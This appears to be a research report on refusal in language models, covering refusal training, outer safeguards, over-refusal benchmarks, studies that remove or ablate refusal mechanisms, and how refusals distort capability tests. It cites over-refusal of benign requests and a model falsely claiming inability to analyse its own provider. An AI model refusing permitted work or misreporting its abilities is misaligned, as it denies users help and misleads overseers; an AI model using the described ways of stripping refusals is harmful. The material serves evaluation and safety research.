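# Refusal in Language Models and What They Can Do When Safeguards Are Relaxed

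## What a refusal is and which parts of a system produce it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer these models to the public as chatbots, coding tools and agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Most of these models decline some requests. For instance, a model may decline to help with a weapon even though it could have written a useful answer. A refusal, in this sense, occurs when the model itself declines a request it may be able to fulfill.

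The company that runs the model usually adds further safeguards around it: instructions that the user never sees, separate detectors that screen the conversation, and rules about who may use which model. Any of these can produce the same short apology. The apology is a nuisance for users and a bigger problem for anyone testing how capable a model is, because a test that ends in one hasn't measured ability.

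### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word in a large body of text. This stage does not specifically train the model to distinguish questions it should answer from those it shouldn't. Given a dangerous question, a model that has only been pretrained will continue the text in whatever way its training data makes likely, which might be an answer, another question, or a forum reply dismissing the asker.

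Post-training turns this text predictor into a model that answers people. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) explains that it fine-tunes its models on inputs formatted as conversations, in which the model plays only one participant. Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches the model what to decline and how.

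The simplest way to teach a model to refuse is by example. People, or another model, write sample conversations, some of which contain a harmful request followed by a polite refusal, and the developer trains the model to reproduce the replies. The model learns the phrasing quickly, but which requests it learns to refuse depends on the samples. If every conversation that mentions explosives ends in a refusal, the model may well decline a question about quarry safety.

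Preference feedback uses comparisons instead. The model writes several answers to one request, a rater picks the best, and the developer trains a second model to predict raters' choices. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers that the second model predicts raters will prefer. Raters can prefer a refusal to a dangerous answer and a helpful answer to a needless refusal, so this training can discourage both mistakes. But raters' choices don't record their reasons, which have to be inferred. If raters pick curt refusals often enough, the model learns to be curt.

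More recently, developers have trained models to reason over a written policy. During training, the model receives the relevant rules, works through how they apply to the request, and then answers. A grader with the same rules scores the result. After enough training, the model can apply the policy without being shown the text. OpenAI described such a method in 2024, calling it "deliberative alignment". Anthropic's older "constitutional AI" also starts from a written set of principles, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) compares the two companies. Developers hope that a model that has learned the reasons behind the rules will handle requests that no one wrote an example for. OpenAI hides much of the model's reasoning from users, partly because it may include thoughts about answers that would break the policy, so a user who gets a refusal usually can't see how close the decision was.

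### One request, followed outward

Suppose a user writes that a scan has found a known flaw in their company's mail server, and asks for code that proves an attacker could exploit it. A security team might want this code before deciding how urgently to patch, but a thief could send the same message word for word. *FORTRESS* (2025), a paper from the data company Scale AI that introduces a test of safeguards, calls such knowledge dual-use. What someone needs to know to make a harmful chemical agent, for example, is also useful for protection and teaching.

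It is easiest to follow the request from the model outward, although in a running service some of the outer checks act first.

The model itself works from the message, the earlier turns, any attached files, and any instructions the company has inserted. It cannot check who owns the server. It can comply, refuse, ask a question, or explain how to confirm the software version and install the patch without giving the working code. The user receives an ordinary reply and can argue with it.

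System instructions are text that the model's maker or an application developer places before the user's message. If that text describes a tool for an internal security team, the model has some reason to treat the request as maintenance. If it describes a homework helper for schoolchildren, the model will probably refuse the same request, even though its parameters are identical. The instructions affect the reply only through the model's interpretation of them. Users typically don't know they are there, and OpenAI says outside developers may not know about the system messages it inserts. The reply therefore looks like the model's own choice even when a hidden instruction influenced it.

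A safety classifier is a detector separate from the model. It screens the request, the answer, or both, and scores how likely the text is to fall into a prohibited category. The provider sets the score at which the system intervenes. A classifier on the input has only the user's words and perhaps some of the earlier conversation, while one on the output has the code itself, which is often more informative than the request. When the score passes the threshold, the user gets an error, a notice, or an answer that breaks off partway, even though the model itself may not have refused and may already have written most of the exploit.

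The provider can hand a flagged request to a less capable model, called a fallback, instead of returning an error. The fallback model has only the text it receives and its own training to work from, and it may refuse or write a weaker answer. The user gets what looks like a normal reply, with or without a notice that another model wrote it. A weaker answer is probably the most misleading outcome for someone measuring ability, because there is no refusal to count.

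Access rules determine which model and safeguards a user gets before anyone types a question. They are based on facts from outside the conversation, such as the user's identity, employer, contract and past behaviour. On an ordinary account, our user may not have access to the strongest model, while a vetted security firm gets that model with some of its safeguards lifted.

Outside testers already examine ability and safeguards separately. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the tests that one developer commissioned before a release. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, and separately tried to get past the safeguards. The research group FAR.AI ran "system-level" tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safeguards.

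### When no answer comes back

Say the user ends up without the code. The model may have refused, but there are other explanations.

A model that doesn't write a requested exploit may be unable to write it. Everyday language blurs inability with refusal, because the stock phrase for a refusal, "I can't help with that", is a statement about ability. In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI asks a model that lacks the ability to carry out an instruction to say so openly and then do what remains of the task, or "simply refuse to comply" if there is no way to proceed. This report doesn't count that last case as a refusal, because the model is unable rather than unwilling. A model can also fail without saying so, by writing code that doesn't run. Developers can partly separate inability from unwillingness by testing a helpful-only model, a version that they have trained to comply with every request.

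Admitting ignorance is different again. If the model doesn't know which version of the software the server runs, it should say so. Some tests allow for this. For example, one index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, includes a set of very hard multiple-choice questions "with an option to decline". A model that declines an algebra question is reporting that it doesn't know the answer, not trying to prevent harm.

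A refusal can also come from a block outside the model. The best evidence that this matters in practice comes from *RefusalBench*, which put identical biological research prompts to 19 leading models in May 2026. Strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The provider's home jurisdiction did not predict refusal, although the sample included only one European model. The provider itself did predict it, and the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs reach its models. The size of this effect is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 78 after allowing for similarity among answers from the same model), but its direction is clear. Because 99.8% of Anthropic's strict refusals carried the same policy reason code, *RefusalBench* attributes the effect to the access path and not to the model's weights (its parameters).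 The figures therefore do not show that the underlying model is unwilling to discuss biology.

Finally, the user may have received an answer with a piece missing. OpenAI's Spec allows for "refusal or safe completion" when a request falls into a restricted category, and a safe completion might explain the flaw and the patch but omit the working code. A yes-or-no label doesn't fit this case well, because the model neither refused nor fully complied. *Do-Not-Answer*, an older test catalogued by Stanford AIMS Lab, used finer labels. It put 939 prompts to six models and labelled each reply for whether it was harmful and for which of six kinds of action the model had taken.

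### Over-refusal and how to score it

Refusing can also do harm. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, uses the term over-refusal for cases where a model incorrectly refuses a benign request. If the person asking really does own the mail server, refusing them leaves a real flaw unproved and perhaps unpatched. In a separate article on security work, Scale Labs complains that most safety benchmarks count every refusal as a success, so they don't account for the legitimate defenders who are denied help by the same mechanisms.

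The version of the test in Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* entry consists of 400 harmful requests, and a classifier judges each reply safe or unsafe. A program that printed "no" to every message would get a perfect score, because the test has no harmless requests that it could lose points for refusing. A very incompetent answer might also be judged safe.

To catch both errors a test needs both kinds of request. XSTest has 450 prompts, and as Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* entry explains, it pairs harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous with unsafe lookalikes. (Asking how to kill a computer process is the classic harmless case.) Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives scores on the two tests for the same six models, all from 2025, with 1 as the maximum:

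| Model | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.97 |

The models score almost the same on XSTest, but on HarmBench Grok-4 gave an unsafe reply more than half the time and GPT-5 almost never did. The XSTest lookalikes may be too easy, or the companies may disagree about which requests to refuse, since HarmBench also covers topics like misinformation, on which policies differ more than they do on chemical weapons. The scores don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that a model can distinguish an innocent question from a similar dangerous one and still answer many requests that are labeled harmful in another test.

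The most recent attempt to combine both errors in a single number is the Safety Index, which Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced on December 1. It combines four public evaluations, including FORTRESS, with a new one that tests whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. Models receive harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm. The index is a weighted average of the refusal rate on the harmful requests and the compliance rate on the harmless ones, with more weight on refusals.

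Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model's overall score is a weighted average, with two thirds of the weight on refusing harmful requests and one third on answering harmless ones. A model that refuses everything gets 100% on the harmful requests and 0% on the harmless ones, which gives it about 67 overall. A model that answers everything gets about 33. A model that refuses 90% of the harmful requests and answers 95% of the harmless ones gets about 92. Refusing everything no longer earns the top score, but with weights like these it still scores well above answering everything.

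Artificial Analysis limited this first version of the index to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right response depends on judgment or context. This makes the scores easier to defend, but it largely leaves out the hard part of the mail-server request, which is working out which of two plausible people is asking, so a model could score very well and still be useless to a security team.

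The index also doesn't test every model in the same condition. Artificial Analysis reaches proprietary models through their makers' APIs, with whatever filters the makers have installed, and runs open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers. This is sensible if the aim is to simulate what a motivated person would face, but it means that a proprietary model's score reflects the model and its filters together, while an open-weight model's score reflects only the model. It therefore matters that the launch article separates refusals by the API from refusals by the model. A provider can retune a classifier in an afternoon, whereas changing what the model declines usually takes more training.

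### The policy behind the refusals

All of these tests depend on someone first sorting requests into those a model should decline and those it should answer. The developer of a commercial model does this sorting, and a few developers publish the result. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior".

The current edition of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the revision to the need for good judgment in situations that instructions don't explicitly address. The company reorganised the document around five values. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and harm minimization bears most directly on refusals. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm means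 respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. So a refusal can rest on a fixed prohibition or on a judgment about consequences. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the new edition also calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the two editions and found the red lines unchanged and the chain of command fundamentally the same. The red lines rule out any use of the models to facilitate the most serious harms, including terrorism, child abuse and the creation of cyber, biological or nuclear weapons. The chain of command ranks instructions by their source. At the top are root rules, which exist only in the Spec and its detailed policies and which no one can override in a conversation. Below them come OpenAI's system-level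 rules, then the application developer's instructions, then the user's, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. Text that the model finds on a web page or in a file has no authority of its own, so the model should ignore a command planted in the mail server's log, and ignoring it would not be a refusal either.

Applied to the mail server, the procedure is roughly that the model gathers every instruction that might apply and discards any that conflict with a higher-ranking one. The user's request survives unless it conflicts with a root rule or a restriction that OpenAI or the developer has added. The red line alone doesn't settle whether proof that one's own server is vulnerable counts as creating a cyber weapon. A developer's statement that the tool serves a security team would help the user's case, and so might a long conversation about patching that same server. The October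 edition has a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want. Two users can therefore send identical words and properly get different answers. Neither the developer nor the user can switch off a root rule by claiming permission. Under the 2025 edition, the model was to default to inaction when two root principles conflicted.

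OpenAI has also tried to write the policy so that it doesn't produce needless refusals. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) promised freedom to explore and debate "without arbitrary restrictions", with guardrails against real harm. The October 2025 edition put as many instructions as possible at the weakest level to avoid being paternalistic. By that standard, needless refusals and dangerous answers both break the policy.

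Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples in the revised Spec have overdetermined answers and don't teach the model, or the reader, what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The mail server is one such case, and if the objection is right, the model's answer there will depend more on the rest of its training than on the published text. 凤凰网, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec and that it is exploring new training methods to close the gap. The 2025 edition included much the same admission.

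## What refusal training changes in a model and what it leaves

Many researchers think that refusal training changes what a model is willing to do and leaves what it knows mostly intact. If they are right, a refusal hides an ability that is still there, and testers who get past the refusal will find it. The argument has four premises:

1. A model acquires its knowledge during pretraining, before it learns to refuse.
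2. Refusal training adds a small control on top of that knowledge and doesn't rewrite it.
3. When the control doesn't act, the knowledge comes out undiminished.
4. Refusal training doesn't make the model noticeably worse at ordinary tasks.

These can fail separately, so evidence for one is not evidence for the rest. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives a more cautious version, the "shallow alignment hypothesis", in which some kinds of post-training change refusals more readily than they change broader knowledge and reasoning. It adds that the evidence so far doesn't establish that post-training affects only style. The hypothesis allows for some damage to knowledge, so the amount of damage matters.

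### Knowledge first, refusal later

Millière notes in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) that a model may already reproduce dangerous information from its training data accurately after pretraining alone, before any refusal training.

The most detailed evidence on timing comes from OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developer, Ai2, publishes saved copies from many stages of training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared 25 of these stages, looking in each for the pattern of internal activity that separates morally loaded sentences from neutral ones. It measured how well patterns matched using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and near 0 for unrelated ones. After 1,000 training steps, the pattern's similarity to its final pretrained form was already 0.869, and by the end of pretraining it was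 0.999. The first stage of post-training lowered the similarity to 0.757, and later stages barely changed the pattern. By contrast, the nearest precursor of the refusal pattern in the pretrained model had a similarity of only 0.155 to the finished version, so post-training seems to build most of that pattern from scratch.

This supports the premise only indirectly. The sentences were about honesty and kindness, and a stable moral pattern doesn't prove that hazardous knowledge, such as chemistry, is equally stable. A simple classifier could also identify the moral content from the model's activity with 100% accuracy at every stage, including the earliest, so that test was too easy to reveal a partial loss.

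### How small the control is

Work up to 2024 found that refusal in open-weight models depends on a small part of the model's computation and that people can undo it with few resources. Later research has complicated the first finding more than the second. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found many internal directions that can each control refusal, where earlier work had found one. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply.

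Reblitz-Richardson's main experiment found that refusal in OLMo-3 depends mostly on a narrow signal of harm. Using 42 pairs of matched requests, Reblitz-Richardson transferred progressively more moral content from one request to its partner inside the model. The share of the full effect on the model's moral judgments rose from 5% to 66%, while the share of the effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter. With so few pairs, this gap isn't statistically secure, although the plateau appeared again in a second batch. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, refusals depended on broad moral content about as much as moral judgments did. Describing refusal as "a small control" therefore fits some model families better than others.

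There are also different kinds of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven sets of prompts that models should decline or wrongly decline, including unsafe requests, requests for abilities the model lacks, and requests too vague to answer. Each set had its own internal signature, often only moderately similar to the others. Yet strengthening any one signature made the model refuse more of everything, including harmless requests. The choice of signature mainly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing context.

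The reverse test gave less uniform results. When Joad and colleagues removed the part tied to safety refusals, those refusals collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague or beyond their abilities. This suggests that refusals from unwillingness and from inability have partly separate sources inside the model, even when they are worded identically, which is useful for measuring ability.

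### What comes out when the control doesn't act

Multiple-choice questions can help show whether a model knows the answer to a question it refuses, because models rarely refuse them. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on a public set of 3,668 questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked each question eight or ten times in open form, and then with four answer options. Both models almost never refused the multiple-choice version. They also picked the right option about as often for questions they usually refused in open form as for questions they never refused in that form.

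The model processes the two formats differently. With an open question, the signal for a refusal builds up gradually over successive layers, the steps of the model's computation. When the question comes with lettered options, the model selects a letter partway through and the refusal signal stays near zero. When Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the parts of Llama that select the letter, the probability of starting a refusal rose only modestly, from under 1% to about 5%, and the rise in Qwen was smaller.

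The result is consistent with knowledge surviving refusal training, but it doesn't show how much survives. Recognising the right answer among four is easier than producing it, and a random guess is right a quarter of the time. The study also compares different questions within one trained model, with no copy from before refusal training, so it can't rule out that training lowered scores on all the questions. The result implies that a good published score on a test like this is almost no evidence of whether the model would refuse in use, since a refusing model and its helpful-only counterpart could score alike while behaving very differently.

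(The same gap between ability and reply may exist outside hazardous subjects. Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, describes a model that analysed other companies readily and claimed to be unable to analyse its own provider, but the evidence is a single conversation.)

### Four abilities instead of one switch

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) separated four things a model can do with a harmful request: write the harmful answer, refuse, explain why the request is harmful, and detect that it is harmful. They impaired one ability at a time and measured the others, much as neurologists learn from patients with damage to one part of the brain.

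The full study covers several models, and the comparison of abilities uses Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. An automated grader scored harmful answers from 0 to 1, giving credit for complying and for specific, relevant detail. A keyword search counted refusals, and another model graded the explanations from 1 to 5. To test detection, the researchers gave the models harmful requests and harmless counterparts and asked for a yes or no on whether each was harmful. They also tested the models on ordinary trivia to see whether general knowledge had suffered. Where the last column gives a range, they had impaired refusal in two different ways.

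| Model and measure | Original | Harmful writing impaired | Refusal impaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: harmful-answer score | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.73–0.78 |
| Llama: harmful requests detected | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama: harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 39–63% |
| Llama: explanation quality | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.0–3.8 |
| Llama: trivia accuracy | 68% | 64% | 63–67% |
| Qwen: harmful-answer score | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.64–0.78 |
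| Qwen: harmful requests detected | 99% | 90% | 18–63% |
| Qwen: harmless requests called harmful | 0% | 8% | 0–12% |
| Qwen: explanation quality | 5.0 | 3.9 | 2.4–3.7 |
| Qwen: trivia accuracy | 69% | 65% | 64–69% |

For the first two columns, the researchers took steps to stop refusals from hiding the other abilities, so comparisons with the last column are approximate.

Their main result is that a model can lose nearly all its ability to write harmful answers and still recognise and explain harm. They describe the other abilities as largely preserved, which seems a little overstated for Llama, since it began to call about a third of harmless requests harmful. But the ability to write harmful answers declined far more than the others, and the sets of parameters that mattered most for each ability hardly overlapped.

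The last column is more relevant to refusal training. Trivia scores fell by at most five points, so the models kept their general knowledge after losing refusal. Their judgment about harm declined more. Under one of the two alterations, Qwen detected only 18% of harmful requests, and some of its explanations were fluent but nonsensical. One attributed the harm of cyberattacks to their high cost. The harmful-answer score went up, but it rises with willingness to answer as well as with detail, so the increase doesn't mean the models had learned anything.

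Here, the loss of refusal also damaged the model's ability to recognize what was harmful, which makes it hard to think of refusal as a single switch that only controls whether the model answers. Reblitz-Richardson found that this effect depends on the model. After the loss of refusal, OLMo-3's accuracy on moral judgments barely changed (from 0.75 to 0.73), but Llama's dropped from 0.75 to about 0.60.

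Refusal still behaves somewhat like a switch. When Orgad and colleagues impaired the models' ability to write harmful text, both models began to refuse almost every request merely to explain why something was harmful. Qwen's refusal rate on these requests rose from 1% to 99%, although the explanations were still reasonably good once the researchers got past the refusals. Refusal seems to be a default that the model returns to when a related ability is damaged. A tester who counted only refusals would have wrongly concluded that Qwen could no longer explain harm.

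Refusal training may also change more than a model's default reply. Orgad and colleagues bypassed OLMo-3's refusals and measured how much harmful writing they could eliminate while giving up no more than ten percentage points of trivia accuracy. They could eliminate about 39% after the model had learned from example conversations and 94% after preference training. The figure for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, was about 40%. Later training therefore seems to concentrate what produces harmful answers in a smaller and more separate part of the model. The researchers say a controlled experiment would be needed to distinguish the effect of safety training from that of additional training in general. They also found that pretrained Qwen models already refused some harmful requests, probably because their pretraining data included examples, so pretraining and later training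 are less distinct than the argument assumes.

When Orgad and colleagues trained the impaired models further, much of the harmful writing returned, although some answers looked like harmful instructions but contained nothing usable. It is too strong to say that refusal training "doesn't rewrite" the model, but the evidence from these models supports the weaker claim that most of the hazardous knowledge remains.

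### What refusal training costs

Researchers call the general ability a model loses to safety training the alignment tax or safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it for reasoning as a difference:

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the model's parameters before safety training, θ is its parameters afterwards, and J is its performance on reasoning tasks. The tax is the size of the drop when Δ is negative. If a model solved 60% of a set of problems before training and 55% afterwards, the tax would be five percentage points. Measuring this requires versions of the same model from before and after safety training, which many studies don't have.

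Early studies found that safety training weakened models' other abilities. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training a model to reason made it less safe, and that safety training afterwards restored its safety but removed some of its reasoning ability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports older findings of losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and even defines the "tax", meaning this loss of ability, as inevitable.

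More recent work suggests that much of the safety tax comes from the training data rather than from refusing itself. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a small Qwen model lost 22.6 points of reasoning performance after training on safety examples written by a model from a different family. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) used examples closer to the model's own way of writing, and the model kept more of its reasoning ability than under ordinary safety fine-tuning, with comparable or better safety. Learning to refuse by imitating another model's style may make a model lose some of its own habits of reasoning. Smaller losses remain even with careful methods. The training schedule in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) made three models safer than standard preference training did, but lowered their scores on MMLU, a broad test of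 academic knowledge, by between 0.9 and 3 points.

The wording of refusals in training data has a much clearer effect on a model's willingness to answer than on its ability. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. The safety replies contained only a stock refusal in one version, only the reasons for refusing in another, and both in a third. Average scores on six standard benchmarks differed between versions by less than one point for Llama-3.1-8B and by about one and a half for Mistral-7B. But Llama complied with 71% of the XSTest questions that are harmless but resemble harmful ones when it was trained on reasons alone, and with 39% when a stock refusal came before the reasons.

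Kim and Kim compare wordings only with one another, not with a model that had no safety training, so their benchmark result doesn't show that refusal training leaves scores unharmed. The averages also hide some variation. On MMLU, Llama did about six points worse with reasons alone than with both parts, while Mistral did about four points better. Swings that large in opposite directions would make a real drop of a point or two hard to detect.

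Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, do compare against an unaltered model, though they test something other than refusal training proper. An adapter is a small set of added parameters that changes a model's behaviour while its original parameters stay fixed. They trained theirs on synthetic conversations and stories about an AI that acts on Anthropic's published principles. In the main experiments, on a model with 4 billion parameters, the adapters raised refusals of benign prompts by 10 to 18 percentage points. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, but coding and tool use got somewhat worse. An agent carrying out a long technical task relies most on coding and tool use, so a test of general knowledge could miss the decline that matters most for such tasks.

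Over-refusal can be a much larger problem than any of these drops in ability. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), two safety methods raised a 7-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on benign XSTest prompts from 1.6% to 41.2% with one method and 36.4% with the other. An evaluator who scored those refusals as wrong answers would report a large loss of ability, even though the model had mostly become less willing to answer.

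Refusal training can therefore weaken a model's other abilities, but the loss of knowledge is often small and developers can reduce it. All of these studies used small models, and a leading developer, with more data and more room to correct side effects, might do better. It is not yet known how much ability the largest commercial models lose.

### Whether wider dispositions are shallow too

Even if refusal is shallow in the sense described so far, a model's wider ethical dispositions, such as its concern for the people an answer might hurt, may go deeper. Some helpful-only models, for instance, express regret after complying or still refuse occasionally, which would be odd if safety training had taught them only to refuse.

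The constitutional adapters provide the best support for the objection. Their training material showed good conduct in difficult situations and contained no harmful requests or jailbreaks, but the best version still improved resistance to jailbreaks spread over several turns by about 30 percentage points, more than three times the gain from strengthening refusal directly. Lowet and Kurzeja also found that one type of adapter worked through internal directions unrelated to the simple refusal direction. A model can evidently learn to refuse harmful requests without using the small control described above. It is less clear whether ordinary commercial training teaches models to do this.

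Millière argues the opposite, that current training gives models shallow behavioural dispositions and no real capacity to deliberate about norms. Developers want a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these aims sometimes conflict. People can notice such a conflict, override their first response and work out which consideration matters more. He says models lack a robust ability to do this, which lets attackers exploit conflicts between norms, and that explicit reasoning hasn't fixed the problem.

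A model may have a real disposition to refuse even if that disposition gives way under pressure. There is also some evidence that deliberation affects whether a model refuses. Reblitz-Richardson found that in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, the final decision followed the reasoning before it and could change in either direction. However, the samples were tiny, with seven requests in one direction and ten in the other. And if good arguments can change a refusal, bad ones can too, which is close to Millière's complaint.

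A disposition can also affect a model's behavior across many subjects and still be easy to change. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* studied models that behaved badly across many subjects after training on bad examples in a narrow area. One internal feature, which the researchers associate with the persona of a helpful assistant, had weakened more than any other. Strengthening it brought the misalignment score below 1%. If one feature has that much influence over a model's general conduct, the model's wider ethics may be about as easy to disturb as its refusals.

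Refusal is distinct from a model's ethical dispositions, which can remain after the model stops refusing. The evidence that these dispositions are hard to remove is much weaker, but they can affect a test even if they are easy to remove. A model that has stopped refusing may still leave out a step or steer towards a safer answer, and its score would then understate what it can do.

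## Telling unwillingness from inability

When a model refuses some tasks in a test, its score depends on how often it refused and how well it did on the tasks it tried. Simple algebra separates these two factors and shows how much is still unknown.

### What a refusal hides

Let r be the share of tasks that the model refuses, and a its success rate on the tasks it attempts. Let b be the success rate it would have had on the refused tasks if it had attempted them. A refused task earns nothing, so the observed score S is

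S = (1 − r)a

The underlying ability C, meaning the share of all the tasks that the model could have solved, is

C = (1 − r)a + rb

Counting refusals as failures can understate what a model is able to do. The gap between its measured score and the score it would get if it tried every task is the share of tasks it refused multiplied by the success rate it would have had on them. A tester can work out the refusal rate and the success rate on attempted tasks from the transcripts, but not the success rate on refused tasks, because the model never tried them.

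Suppose a model gets 100 tasks, refuses 40 and solves 30 of the other 60. Its refusal rate r is 0.4, its success rate a on the tasks it attempts is 0.5, and its score is 30%. Its ability could be anywhere from 30%, if it would have failed every task it refused, to 70%, if it would have solved them all. If b is 0.6, meaning it would have solved 24 of the 40, its ability is 54%, nearly twice its score.

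Refusals leave a range of possible abilities as wide as the refusal rate, and a bigger test doesn't narrow it. If a model scores 30% on 100 tasks, chance adds an uncertainty of about nine points either side. With 1,000 tasks that shrinks to about three points, but if the model still refuses 40% of them, the range from refusal is still 40 points wide. A model that refuses every task scores zero whatever it can do, and refusal did produce a zero for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

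Refusals also make it hard to compare models. Say one model refuses 10 of the 100 tasks and solves 45, while another refuses 40 and solves 36. The first has the higher score, but its ability lies between 45% and 55% and the second's lies between 36% and 76%. The second model could be anywhere from 19 points worse to 31 points better. For the same reason, retraining a model to refuse more will lower its score even if its ability hasn't changed.

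All of this assumes that the tester has sorted the replies correctly. Joad and colleagues found that models also decline tasks they can't do, often in the same words they use to decline tasks they won't do. If 10 of the 40 refusals in the example were really reports of inability, they belong with the failures. The score is still 30%, but r drops to 0.3 and the highest score the model could have achieved drops from 70% to 60%. The tester also has to leave out any answers from a fallback model, which would otherwise be counted as attempts by the model being tested.

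Refusals are especially disruptive in long tasks, where an agent might work through dozens of steps and a refusal at any one of them can end the task. If a model refuses 2% of steps, independently of one another, it will refuse at least once in about 45% of 30-step tasks. A refusal rate that looks negligible in conversation can therefore cause tests to greatly underestimate what the model can do as an agent.

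### Why success on attempted tasks is a poor guide

If we drop the refused tasks and report a, we are assuming that b equals a, since (1 − r)a + ra = a. In the example, we would report 50%.

The model refuses tasks that look dangerous, and these may be harder or easier than the rest, so its success rate on the tasks it attempts may not reflect its overall ability. Suppose it can solve 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. Out of 100 tasks, it attempts 60, half easy and half hard, and solves 24 easy tasks and 6 hard ones. If the 40 refused tasks were all hard, it would have solved 8 of them, and its overall ability is 38%. If they were all easy, it would have solved 32, and its overall ability is 62%. The transcripts of the attempted tasks would be identical in both cases.

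In practice, b could be lower than a, because the later stages of a hazardous project may be both the most alarming to read and the most difficult. But b could also be higher, because a model may be most likely to refuse questions about famous textbook dangers, which its training data covers well, and may answer obscure questions whose significance it misses. Epifantsev and colleagues' multiple-choice results suggest that a and b can be close, but that may not hold for agents carrying out long tasks.

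### Measuring the refused tasks

The direct way to find b is to give the refused tasks to a version of the model that will attempt them, which is the main use of a helpful-only model. Suppose the helpful-only version attempts 38 of the 40 refused tasks and solves 22. If it is otherwise as capable as the ordinary version, b is between 22/40 and 24/40, and the model's ability is between 52% and 54%, a range of 2 points instead of 40.

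The tester should also run the helpful-only version on the 60 tasks that the ordinary version attempted. If it solves 30 of them, as the ordinary version did, it is probably a fair substitute. If it solves only 27, the extra training or the different stage of development may have weakened it a little, and the 22 successes are probably an underestimate.

Anthropic used a version like this to test Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released to vetted users in September 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026), a public account of the tests before release, describes two thresholds for biological and chemical risk. The lower one concerns significantly helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the higher one concerns replacing the rare experts a team would need to develop new ones. Refusals lowered the model's performance in the automated tests for the lower threshold, in expert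 red teaming (where specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities) and in uplift trials, so several of the scores come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through training.

Removing the outside filters leaves the model's own training in place, and in these tests that training was enough to keep the scores low. Yet Anthropic at one point describes Mythos 5.1 itself as having no safeguards, so a tester who is offered "the model without safeguards" should ask which safeguards the developer means.

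Anthropic found that even the helpful-only snapshot occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dual-use or harmful biology tasks, as the helpful-only version of the previous model, Mythos 5, had done. One possible reason is that models pick up some refusals before any safety training, as Orgad and colleagues found with pretrained Qwen models. Anthropic believes the remaining refusals don't significantly affect its conclusions.

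Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. Leftover refusals could only have lowered these scores, so correcting for them would strengthen the finding for the lower threshold. Anthropic concluded that the model does not reach the higher threshold, but hidden ability could overturn that conclusion. It ran the automated tests for the higher threshold on the final version of the model, and it names refusals as a problem only for the other tests.

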